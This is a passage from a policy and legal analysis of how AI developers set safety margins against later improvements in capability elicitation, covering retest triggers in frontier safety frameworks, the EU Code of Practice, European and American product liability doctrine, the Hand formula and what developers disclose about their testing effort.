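To set a margin, a developer also needs to know how much the best available elicitation improves each month. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to estimate this from Davidson and colleagues' data in their post *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*. They call their rates very rough and conclude that the data were insufficient. They report that the measure itself had problems, that their parameters were largely guesses, and that they couldn't define the "average task" well. They wanted experiments on how enhancements combine and on tasks closer to dangerous capabilities.

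In March 2024, METR ran a direct experiment on models that are now long out of date. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as building a small web server or repairing a faulty one, which it kept separate from the tasks it used to develop its agents. In a basic scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks before OpenAI's further training, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%.

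METR then tried to improve on this with more tools, better prompts and a second model, which it had trained on almost 9,000 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score only to 38%, a difference small enough to be chance. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve performance greatly once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, though it expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

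This result is weaker evidence for a small margin than it seems. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, left out several obvious techniques and didn't focus on dangerous tasks, where OpenAI's training might have left more room for improvement. On the other hand, METR chose tasks at a difficulty that would separate these agents, which may have exaggerated the differences. Two public scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one, so a gap can also arise because the developer's original set-up was poor.

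The scaffold and budget results for newer models show larger effects, but they compare set-ups at one time, and a margin depends on how much a fixed model improves over months. METR's later work on time horizons doesn't measure that improvement either. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others, and it treats the horizons as lower bounds without measuring how far below the true values they might be.

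A developer could collect the missing data itself by keeping its old models and retesting them every six months on the same unpublished tasks with the latest public methods. It would soon have a record of how quickly test results become outdated.

### Margins and retests in written policies

Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety margin, or "buffer", which can be built into the scoring. For example, they cited Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded on 10% of its attempts, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks.

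In its report on the 2024 evaluations of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic said its teams had informally estimated what three more months of better elicitation would do without further initial training. The teams gave the model about a 30% chance of crossing the company's warning line for autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. They gave it the same chance of crossing at least one of the lines for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a 5% chance of crossing the line for hacking. The chance of crossing at least one line in any of these areas was therefore between 30% and 65%, depending on how far the outcomes overlapped.

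Those are high odds for a single quarter, but Anthropic had set the warning lines well below the level it considered dangerous. An employee who had contributed to the forecasts later cautioned against putting much confidence in the 30%, because some colleagues may have been thinking of the current tests and others of tests the company had not yet written. The employee also opposed pausing work whenever a forecast reached some figure, because they thought this would distort the forecasts.

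Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had two triggers for a new comprehensive assessment. The first was a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute" since the last model assessed this way, meaning an improvement equal to training that older model with four times as much computation. This unit resembles compute-equivalent gain. The second was six months of accumulated elicitation methods. Anthropic used calendar time for this trigger because it had no way to measure the improvement more precisely.

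The calendar trigger partly answers Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, since it applied to existing models as well as new ones and didn't depend on any training. But the six-month interval was fixed, so if a much better scaffold had appeared a week after a test, the trigger alone would not have required Anthropic to look at it for almost half a year. The policy did let the Responsible Scaling Officer order an assessment sooner.

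In a footnote to the same policy, Anthropic promised a safety margin in case someone altered a model through the company's own fine-tuning products, or stole it and improved it in the months after testing. It gave no figure and acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate. A separate criterion required informal forecasts of how much widely available elicitation would improve by the next round of testing, and how the model would score then. The policy didn't specify how bad a forecast had to be to change the decision.

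For a model just below a threshold, the officer could restrict further training until the stricter safeguards were ready. That would slow development of the next model but would not limit the capabilities outsiders could elicit from the current one.

Google DeepMind uses early warning evaluations, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level. Its framework says it may run them more often, or change the alert threshold, if progress suggests that its "safety buffer is no longer adequate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes this wording, gives the company 25% for how it accounts for post-training enhancements. The paper can only infer that the buffer is for later enhancements, and it asks which enhancements and forecasts the buffer is based on. The word "may" also allows the company to decide not to test more often.

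The EU's rules go furthest. Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's Code requires a safety margin whenever a signatory decides that a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for capability improvements after the assessment, safeguards that fail, and uncertainty in the assessment, such as under-elicitation or the accuracy of similar past assessments. Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to give the AI Office details of its margin and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

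Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The Code's examples include access to additional tools, a larger inference budget and better evaluation methods, none of which requires a change to the weights. The company should update the report within a reasonable time after it learns of the problem. If the company is making the change itself, it must finish the update before customers get the change.

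For their most capable models, signatories must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it is able and inclined to do, and what its set-up allows it to do) haven't changed. This exception covers only the six-monthly update. A developer might use it by arguing that a model with the same weights has the same capabilities whatever scaffold the public is using. The developer would still have to respond to a scaffold that showed its old assessment was materially wrong, because the Code treats better evaluation methods as a separate reason to update.

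Measure 4.2 also requires a company to act before a threshold is reached if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. Under that rule, a company that estimated a 30% chance of crossing a real threshold within three months would find it hard to justify doing nothing.

### How long a margin lasts

Suppose better elicitation improves a model as much as a fivefold increase in training computation every year, and the developer has left a fourfold margin. The number of months before the margin runs out is

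12 × log 4 / log 5 ≈ 10.3

For other margins and rates, the margin replaces the 4 and the yearly gain replaces the 5.

| Yearly gain from better elicitation | Fourfold margin lasts | Sixfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 24 months | 31 months |
| 5× | 10.3 months | 13.4 months |
| 10× | 7.2 months | 9.3 months |
| 20× | 5.6 months | 7.2 months |

None of these yearly rates was measured. Davidson and colleagues' figure of 5 is for single enhancements on particular tests, not a year's progress. The table is more useful for finding how fast elicitation can improve before a given margin runs out. A developer that leaves a fourfold margin and retests every six months is covered as long as elicitation improves by less than sixteenfold a year. If each retest takes a month, the margin has to last seven months, and the limit falls to about elevenfold.

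Model upgrades use up the same margin. Under Anthropic's fourfold trigger, a new model 3.9 times better than the last one assessed would not have needed a comprehensive assessment on that ground. If the older model had a sixfold margin, the new one starts with a margin of only about 1.5, which lasts a little over three months at a fivefold yearly gain. A developer therefore has to choose its margin and its retest triggers together.

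Most tests give scores in points, so a developer has to convert its margin into a multiple of training computation. The invented developer has a score of 20 and a threshold of 50, a margin of 30 points. If ten times more training computation would add 50 points, that margin is equivalent to a factor of 10^(30/50), or about four. This is the same margin as in the example above, so it should last ten months.

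The outsiders crossed the threshold after three months, partly because the developer had already lost most of its margin on release day. A proper test would have given a score of about 40, leaving a margin of ten points. That margin was equivalent to a factor of about 1.6, or roughly three and a half months of progress at the assumed rate. A month after release, the new scaffold added 15 points at once, equivalent to a factor of two, or about five months of average progress. Elicitation improves in jumps, so a margin that would be enough on average can run out early.

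The two parts of the loss have different remedies. Better testing would have recovered the 20 points, but only a larger margin or retesting promptly could have dealt with the scaffold. A developer shouldn't count on a margin set aside for later advances to cover careless testing as well, although the Code requires the margin to allow for both.

### No margin, an unexplained margin and no retest

A developer has left no margin if it releases a model that scores 48 against a threshold of 50, with ordinary safeguards and no allowance for later elicitation gains. Critics can often see this from the published numbers, but they should first check whether the threshold already contains a buffer, as Anthropic's scoring rule did in 2023. A developer that applied the stronger safeguards because it was unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, doesn't need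 a margin below that threshold.

An unexplained margin is harder to judge from outside. The hypothetical developer's 30-point margin looks generous and might have been enough, but if nobody at the company can explain why it chose 30 instead of 10 or 60, the company can't tell when the margin has stopped being adequate. Past results would be a good justification. For instance, the developer might have found that three older models gained 8, 12 and 15 points in the six months after their tests, and chosen 25 to allow for a bigger jump. Using the same margin for every risk would be a bad sign, because inference budgets affect hacking scores far more than scores on medical questions.

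No reliable yearly rate exists for elicitation advances, so it is unfair to demand a precise calculation, but a developer can still be expected to show its assumptions. In its footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic was candid about the difficulty but didn't indicate whether the headroom was a factor of 1.5 or 10. The Code makes such vagueness riskier for signatories, because the AI Office receives the details of the margin and can compare them with what happened later.

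A developer can also choose a sensible margin, explain it well and then fail to retest when new methods appear. If it knew that a much better public scaffold had come out but did not revisit its assessment for eight months, the original release decision may have been sound, but the delay was a fault. A signatory to the Code cannot easily claim that it did not know about the scaffold, because the Code requires monitoring after release and suggests watching software repositories and public forums. It cannot claim this at all if someone outside the company sent it a demonstration.

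Developers don't have to repeat a full assessment each time someone posts a new prompt online. They can run a new scaffold on a sample of the old tasks and measure how much of the margin it uses. If the margin is 25 points, a gain of two can wait for the next scheduled test, but a gain of 20 needs follow-up sooner because one more advance of ordinary size could take the model over the threshold.

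Davidson and colleagues point out that developers may need a smaller buffer if they monitor how people use a model and can stop dangerous enhancements. A company that hosts its own model can restrict features, limit how often customers use them, or withdraw the model. The company can also add safeguards for all users if a retest goes badly.

The developer of an open-weight model has none of these options, so the margin at release has to cover every later advance that matters. If elicitation gains were fivefold each year, covering three years would require a margin of a factor of 125. Gains probably wouldn't continue at that rate for that long on one set of weights, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that frozen weights eventually impose a ceiling, but nobody can determine that ceiling from tests before release. Worst-case fine-tuning before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, achieves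 some of the later gains in advance, which reduces the margin the developer has to guess.

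## The state-of-the-art and development-risk defences as models

Courts have dealt with medicines and asbestos that seemed acceptable when sold but were later found to be dangerous. A developer is in a similar position if its model crosses a threshold because of a scaffold that appeared after release. Product liability law, which makes the maker of a defective product compensate people injured by the product, has long had to settle when such later knowledge counts against the maker. In a negligence case the injured person must show that the maker was careless, whereas under strict liability a defect is enough. The development-risk defence softens strict liability by excusing a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. American lawyers usually discuss the same problem as "state of the art".

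These rules determine who pays for an injury, but a dispute about elicitation can arise before anyone is hurt. Applying them to elicitation requires defining the "defect". In the invented case, the defect could be releasing a model that can solve at least half of the hacking tasks with only ordinary safeguards in place. A proper test on release day, without the bug and with repeated attempts, would have produced a score of 40 instead of 20. The later scaffold accounts for the other 15 points of the gap.

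### Knowledge that a maker could have reached

*Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1985) makes a producer liable for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if it was not careless. Article 7(e) exempts a producer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it first supplied the product. The Council wanted to divide the risk fairly between producers and injured people, but it allowed each country to omit this defence.

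The leading ruling on the development-risk defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), Case C-300/95. British law defined the defence by what "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to discover. The European Commission complained that this would excuse any company that took its industry's usual precautions, which would turn strict liability into negligence. The court dismissed the complaint, partly because the Commission could not cite a British judgment that had read the law that way.

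The court still interpreted Article 7(e) strictly. The producer must prove that even the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, regardless of the industry's safety standards or what the particular company knew. But that knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation, and the court left national courts to work out what "accessible" means.

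The law firm Hogan Lovells recounts an example from the Advocate General, the court's adviser in the case. Knowledge is accessible if an American university publishes it in an international English-language journal, but not if an academic in Manchuria publishes similar research in Chinese, in a journal that doesn't circulate outside the region. Hogan Lovells adds that digital search was in its infancy in 1997. Today, a scaffold in a public code repository is accessible on the day it appears, whatever language its instructions are in.

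In 2001, the English High Court considered knowledge that a company keeps to itself, in a case brought against the blood authorities by people infected with hepatitis C through blood transfusions. According to an account on Mondaq, the judge, Mr Justice Burton, took the Manchurian example to mean unpublished research kept inside one company's laboratory, and did not regard such research as accessible. By analogy, a developer need not have matched a scaffold that a rival kept private, though the EU's Code of Practice is unclear on this point. The analogy does not extend to the developer's own private scaffold, because a developer can hardly claim not to know about its own work.

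Burton was much stricter about known risks. The blood authorities knew that some donations carried the virus but could not at first tell which ones. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Liability for defective blood products*, he ruled that a producer can't use Article 7(e) once it knows of the defect, or should know of it from accessible information. The producer's inability to avoid the harm by taking precautions was irrelevant to how much safety the public could expect.

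Whether the defence protects the invented developer depends on how a court defines what there was to discover. If the issue is whether anyone could have got the model to 50 on release day, the defence probably succeeds, because the best available methods gave 40. The bug doesn't affect this, since the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered and not on how well this company behaved. But if the issue is whether the developer should have known that later scaffolds often raise a model's score, the hepatitis ruling suggests the defence would fail, because the general risk was known even if nobody could say which model would gain fifteen points.

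The developer could reply that the bag of blood was already infected when it was transfused, whereas the scaffold didn't yet exist when the developer released the model. That difference is real, but METR was recommending a margin for later elicitation in March 2024, so it would be hard to call the risk undiscoverable.

### The period of control

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive and explicitly covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Article 11 keeps the development-risk defence, but the maker must now prove that the objective state of knowledge did not allow discovery of the defect when it released the product "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A maker has control for as long as it can supply software updates.

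A developer that hosts its own model would probably have to show that nobody could have discovered the defect at any time while it controlled the model. Because Article 11 of the European Union's directive uses the word "or", a developer could argue that ignorance on release day is enough. That reading is unlikely, because the recital on this defence mentions only the period of control, and Article 11's reference to that period would have little purpose if release-day ignorance always sufficed.

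For the invented developer, the defence then depends on the date of the injury. Someone hurt two weeks after release would face much the same defence as under the old directive, because the scaffold didn't exist yet. By eight weeks, the scaffold had been public for a month and the developer could have run it, so someone hurt then would not face that defence. The developer can keep the defence only by retesting, which the EU Code already requires in some circumstances.

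Under the new directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, a description that fits third-party scaffolds. A maker normally isn't liable for a defect that arose after release, but this defence doesn't apply if the defect lies in software under the maker's control or in a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A better version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so a developer can strengthen its safeguards in December without conceding that the March ones were inadequate.

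The new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, a date the EU corrected by one day in May 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, so it is uncertain whether it covers hosted models. A substantial modification, including one made through a software update, brings a product under the rules in force at the time of the change. A model released in the autumn of 2026 could therefore come under the new rules if its developer substantially modified it after that date.

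EU countries have to write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many have been slow. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and twelve more with draft laws. In November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished and expected numerous countries to struggle to meet the deadline. That count seems to conflict with A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), which reports that Germany published its act on October 27. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had still not published a draft on December 4, although the responsible department said it would be on time.

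The countries also differ on the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. The same elicitation gap could therefore be excusable in Germany but not in Finland.

Since leaving the EU, Britain has kept its version of the 1985 rules. Its Law Commission is consulting on changes until January 14, 2027. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) describes one proposal, which is to treat software and AI systems as products.

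### The split among American courts

American product liability is mostly state law, and state courts have disagreed about how to treat knowledge gained after a product was sold. In *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey*, which the Texas Supreme Court decided in 1980, a man's fishing boat hit a stump and threw him into the water, then circled back with its motor running and killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a switch that cuts the motor when the driver falls out. The seller replied that it could not have obtained such a switch when it sold the boat in 1973.

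The court let the jury hear that evidence and upheld the verdict for the seller. It distinguished industry custom, which is what companies usually do, from the state of the art, which covers the scientific knowledge of the time, the cost of a safer design and the practical difficulty of making it. The dissenting judges thought the switch was a cheap device based on an old idea, so the industry had lacked only the willingness to install it.

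Under the majority's approach, the hypothetical developer has a good case on the scaffold, because nobody could have used it on release day. The dissent suggests a harder question, whether the scaffold's components were already known. Project Naptime, for example, relied largely on published ideas about letting models reason and run code. A critic could argue that anyone who tried could have combined the known parts, though many inventions look that way in hindsight.

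In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court went furthest against manufacturers. Workers with asbestos diseases sued companies that had sold asbestos products without a warning, and the companies wanted to argue that nobody had known of the danger at the time. The court refused to allow this defence. It reasoned that manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices, that liability would encourage them to invest in safety research, and that juries would struggle to reconstruct what scientists could have known decades earlier.

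Under *Beshada* the hypothetical developer loses, however well it tested. The argument about research has some force for AI, because the large developers strongly influence how advanced elicitation is. If they spend little on it, the state of the art stays low and is easier for all of them to meet. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil likewise favours strict liability for some AI harms, because a negligence case would tend to focus on whether the developer skipped a particular known precaution. But a rule that makes developers liable whether or not they were careful can't help anyone decide whether a developer tested carefully.

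Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, the same New Jersey court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. Lederle made an antibiotic that had permanently discoloured a child's teeth. The court held a drug maker responsible for dangers that the maker knew of or should have known of, judged by the standard of an expert in the field. Lederle, not the patient, had to prove that the information had not been reasonably available. A maker that learned of a danger later might also have to warn people then.

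*Feldman* fits elicitation disputes better than *Beshada*. Under *Feldman*, the invented developer would have to show that the scaffold wasn't available on release day, which it could do easily. It would also have to show that it could not have known of the bug or the gain from repeated attempts, and a team of experts with its own logs could not show that. It would also have to act once it learned, or should have learned, of the scaffold.

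### Industry custom

Companies accused of weak testing may answer that their competitors test the same way. *The T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeals case from 1932, is the classic American authority against that answer. Two tugs lost coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, and a prudent captain who heard the weather reports would have gone into harbour. Few tug owners supplied receivers then, but Judge Learned Hand held that the tugs should have had them, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available device.

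OpenAI's published tests of o3 and Anthropic's published tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet both left out rewriting the prompt after a failure. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, neither company could defend the omission by showing that the other had left out the same step. The EU Code has a similar effect because it defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice.

Ignoring good practice elsewhere in the industry can also count against a company. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) argue in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that developers increase their legal exposure if they don't use the industry's leading safety practices, including rigorous testing. But *The T.J. Hooper* concerned a device that any tug owner could buy. In the invented case, it therefore supports a critic's points about the bug and the repeated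 attempts, and not about the scaffold.

### The Hand formula

Hand gave a more general test of carelessness in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while the employee who should have been on board was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving the precaution out is careless if

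*B* < *P* × *L*

More testing never removes the whole risk, so the relevant probability is the amount by which the testing reduces it. Suppose a further round of elicitation costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points. The expected saving is 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million, which is five times the cost, so skipping the round would be careless. Any reduction above 0.02 percentage points would justify the cost.

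An extra round of testing makes the public safer only if it changes what the developer does, so the reduction in the probability of loss is a product of several factors. The extra round might have a 10% chance of showing that the model is over the threshold. If it is, there might be a 2% chance that someone causes the loss despite the ordinary safeguards, and stronger safeguards might halve that chance. The reduction is then 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points.

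The burden includes the expected cost of stronger safeguards as well as the testers' bill. If the safeguards would cost $30 million and there is a 10% chance of needing them, they add $3 million, for a total of $5 million, which is still well below $10 million. A launch delay could reverse the result, since a $20 million delay would bring the burden to $22 million even without the safeguards. A court might not count the full cost of the delay, because revenue that moves to a rival for a few weeks is a loss to the company but not to society. The developer could also have avoided much of that cost by starting the tests earlier.

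Unlike a state-of-the-art standard, the formula gives a developer a reason to stop testing. If a second $2 million round would cut the chance of an attack by only 0.01 percentage points, it would save an expected $1 million, and a reasonable developer could leave it out. But the inputs are guesses. If the estimate for the first round had been ten times lower, skipping that round would have been reasonable too, and no developer can measure the chance of a $10 billion attack that finely. A critic must also use the probabilities as they looked before the test, because extra testing looks far more valuable once the outsiders have published a score of 55.

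Cheap precautions mostly avoid this problem. In the invented case, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, at about $10 an attempt, would have cost $10,000. With $10 billion at stake, that is worth paying if it cuts the chance of the loss by more than one in a million. Reading the logs closely enough to find the bug would have cost even less. Both precautions are reasonable under any plausible estimate for a model that might be dangerous.

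The case of the scaffold is less clear. If inventing it would have taken 3,000 hours at $200 an hour, the cost would have been $600,000, and the break-even reduction in risk would be 0.006 percentage points. The Hand formula could require that research even if nobody had built such a scaffold, which would make the formula stricter than the development-risk defence. Much depends on how likely the research seemed to succeed, because if the developer's team had only a 5% chance of finding the scaffold, success would have had to cut the risk by 0.12 percentage points.

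### The verdicts compared

The rules agree much more about the bug and the single attempts than about the scaffold.

| Rule | Bug and single attempts | Scaffold that appeared a month after release |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 directive | Don't affect the defence | Defence probably succeeds, unless a court treats later gains as a known risk |
| 2024 directive, hosted model | Don't affect the defence | Defence probably fails for injuries after the scaffold became public |
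| *Boatland* | Better testing was feasible | Evidence favours the developer |
| *Beshada* | Make no difference | Developer is liable |
| *Feldman* | Developer should have known | No fault at release, but a possible duty to warn later |
| *The T.J. Hooper* | Industry custom is no excuse | Not available, so no fault |
| Hand formula | Careless, because the remedies were cheap | Depends on how promising the research looked |

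A careless developer may still owe nothing, because a negligence claim requires that the carelessness caused the injury. If the hypothetical developer had fixed the bug and allowed repeated attempts, it would have reported 40, stayed below its threshold and released the model with the same safeguards. To win, an injured person would have to show that a careful company would have added safeguards at 40, only ten points below the threshold. Someone complaining that the developer broke a promise to use the best available method wouldn't have to show this.

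### Who has to prove what

Under both directives, the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and the maker must prove the defence. For an elicitation gap, outsiders would have to produce a higher score that is sound, and the developer would then have to show that the methods behind it weren't accessible. This division seems fair because the developer knows what its testers had read and tried, and the outsiders know how they got their score.

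The new directive also helps claimants who lack access to a company's internal evidence. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example. The maker can rebut these presumptions. A&O Shearman reports that Germany's act goes further by letting courts order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers and supervisory authorities.

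Courts also presume a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A claimant might argue that the AI Act's duty to evaluate models is such a requirement. If a court agreed, it could presume the whole product defective because the developer failed to use state-of-the-art elicitation, but this argument is untested.

A researcher who has found a gap but hasn't been harmed by it can't use these legal tools. Outsiders who want to hold a developer to its framework can't get a court order for its records, and no presumption arises against the developer if it stays silent. They can still borrow the law's reasoning about who should explain what.

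### Hosted models and published weights

The new directive's period of control suits a hosted model, since the developer can change its safeguards for every user at once. It fits published weights badly, because the developer can post a new version but can't make anyone use it, and an attacker has no reason to replace a capable copy with a safer one. A claimant could argue that the developer still has the "ability to supply software updates" that defines control, but the developer could cite a recital that excludes liability for missing security updates if their installation is beyond its control.

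If the developer is right, the defence for an open-weight model depends only on what was known on release day, and a scaffold that appears a month later doesn't weaken it. An open-weight model would then face an easier test than a model its developer can still correct after release. For safety it should face the harder one, so the legal defence is a poor guide to how large a safety margin should be.

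Responsibility for further training is also hard to assign. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market counts as the maker of the modified product. Where product safety rules don't define "substantial", a change qualifies under the directive if it raises the level of risk and the original maker did not foresee it in the initial risk assessment. A developer that foresaw malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, might therefore keep responsibility that a less thorough developer could pass to whoever modified the model. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but it isn't settled which open-weight releases fall under that exception.

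### Attackers, businesses and stricter promises

Even a clear elicitation gap may not lead to a successful claim under the new directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used professionally. Most of a $10 billion loss from an attack on companies would fall outside it. It is also unclear whether a model is defective because a criminal could use it. The recitals treat misuse as foreseeable when it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and their examples are inattentive workers and children. However, a maker's liability for a defective product isn't reduced because a third party contributed to the damage, such as a hacker exploiting a flaw.

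Courts may take years to resolve such points. An older study for the European Commission by the Italian research foundation Fondazione Rosselli described the use of the 1985 defence as "still rather limited", and because few companies have invoked it, there is little case law to draw on.

A developer's promise can also be stricter than the law. The development-risk defence excuses a maker for what nobody could have known, but a developer that promises to fine-tune every model, or to spend 1% of its compute on elicitation, can't excuse skipping that step by showing that it would have found nothing. If a developer promises without exceptions that a model will stay below a threshold, it has voluntarily accepted something close to the liability in *Beshada*, which covered even unknowable risks.

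Anthropic's 2025 policy came nearer to a development-risk clause, with its exception for surprising advances in "widely accessible" enhancements. That wording was more favourable to the company than the European Court of Justice's test of accessible knowledge. A method published in a journal that needed expensive custom infrastructure would count as accessible under the court's test, but might not be "widely accessible" under the policy. Anthropic could also rewrite its exception, as it did in 2026, whereas a manufacturer can't limit its liability to an injured person under the directive, either by contract or by announcing a new policy.

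## What developers and outside testers disclose about their effort

Each side in a dispute over an elicitation gap usually has to argue from what the other has published, because neither can force the other to hand over its records.

### The facts each side should publish

Nine facts about a test would let a reader work out most of what caused a gap.

| Fact | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether both sides tested the same weights, or the developer tested an earlier version than the one it released |
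| Safeguards | Whether refusals and filters were active, and how the testers scored refusals |
| Scaffold | Whether a better one existed on the day of the test |
| Tools | Whether the model could run code, and whether internet access could have supplied the answer |
| Inference budget | Whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped |
| Attempts | Whether one success in several tries counts as a success |
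| Fine-tuning | Whether training removed refusals, drew out a skill or taught one |
| Staff time | How many hours went into elicitation, as opposed to building the test |
| Failure analysis | How many failed runs somebody read, and which faults they repaired |

Testers have to report these facts separately for each test. If a developer says it used scaffolds and repeated attempts in its evaluations, readers can't tell whether it used either in a particular hacking test where an outsider got a better result. Testers should also give the date of each test.

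### What company reports contained in 2025

Critics of the spring 2025 reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that the companies listed scores without explaining why those scores showed a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet the company kept it below the High threshold without saying what result would have changed that decision. Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 had generally done better than an older model on three cyber ranges.

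The critics also thought the companies got too little performance out of their models. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for the model known as Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already scored 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6, so the gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then about 0.72 after allowing for several attempts. These examples are hand-picked, and the models are long out of date. Outsiders could not check how typical the examples were because the companies had published too little about their methods.

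In its November 2025 comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute looked for the elicitation techniques that the EU Code gives as examples. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud it found no mention of any. The other three had reported the following:

| Technique | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger budgets or repeated attempts | Hacking, weapons and alignment tests | Hacking and AI research tests | Hacking, AI research and deception tests |
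| Scaffolds | Hacking tests | Used "where relevant" | Hacking, AI research and deception tests |
| Tools | Hacking and weapons tests | Hacking tests | Hacking tests |
| Improved prompts | Weapons tests, after analysis of failures | Used "where relevant" | Hacking and weapons tests |
| Helpful-only model | Weapons tests | Used "where relevant" | None listed |

Some disclosures are precise. Google DeepMind gave its models 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests, and in AI research tests it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in total for each. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at each hacking exercise, but its report on GPT-5 didn't specify which tests used a scaffold or a helpful-only model. An outsider who beat one of OpenAI's scores would have had to guess whether a scaffold explained the difference.

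The comparison covers only what companies reported, so it can't show how well they used a technique. It also doesn't count a description of a test as a description of elicitation, and some companies described only their tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a companion table, credits one developer with describing how it modelled threats and built its hacking challenges. That description explains why the developer chose its tasks, but not how hard it tried to get the model to solve them.

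*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI published in December 2025, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, based on what companies promise rather than what they report. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%. SaferAI also published each company's mark on every criterion, with quotations and reasons, so readers interested in elicitation don't have to rely on the overall scores.

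SaferAI acknowledges that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. A developer may test and disclose more or less than its framework requires. The marks are more useful for judging whether a commitment is specific enough to check a disclosure against. SaferAI concluded that the commitments are often so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

### GPT-6 Astra against the list

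In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra reaches its Critical threshold in cybersecurity, so a higher hacking score from outside testers wouldn't contradict any claim of inability. They could still challenge the claims that Astra falls short of Critical in biology and chemistry, and short of High in AI self-improvement.

For biology, OpenAI provides much of what critics asked for in 2025. It tested both the ordinary model and a helpful-only version on three new prediction tasks, and published the level of performance it would treat as a warning.

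| Test | Ordinary model | Helpful-only model | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI says these levels were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Because the 0.60 level is now public, critics can argue that it is too high.

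OpenAI also explains its scoring of refusals, which made a large difference on an older set of 60 biology questions. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%. OpenAI then counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as a success, which raised the score to 90%, above the experts' 80%. SecureBio, which tested Astra for OpenAI before the release, leaves refusals out of its calculations. On the same questions, that method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. An outsider who reported 86% or 90% against the developer's 63% might appear to have found a large elicitation gap when only the scoring differed.

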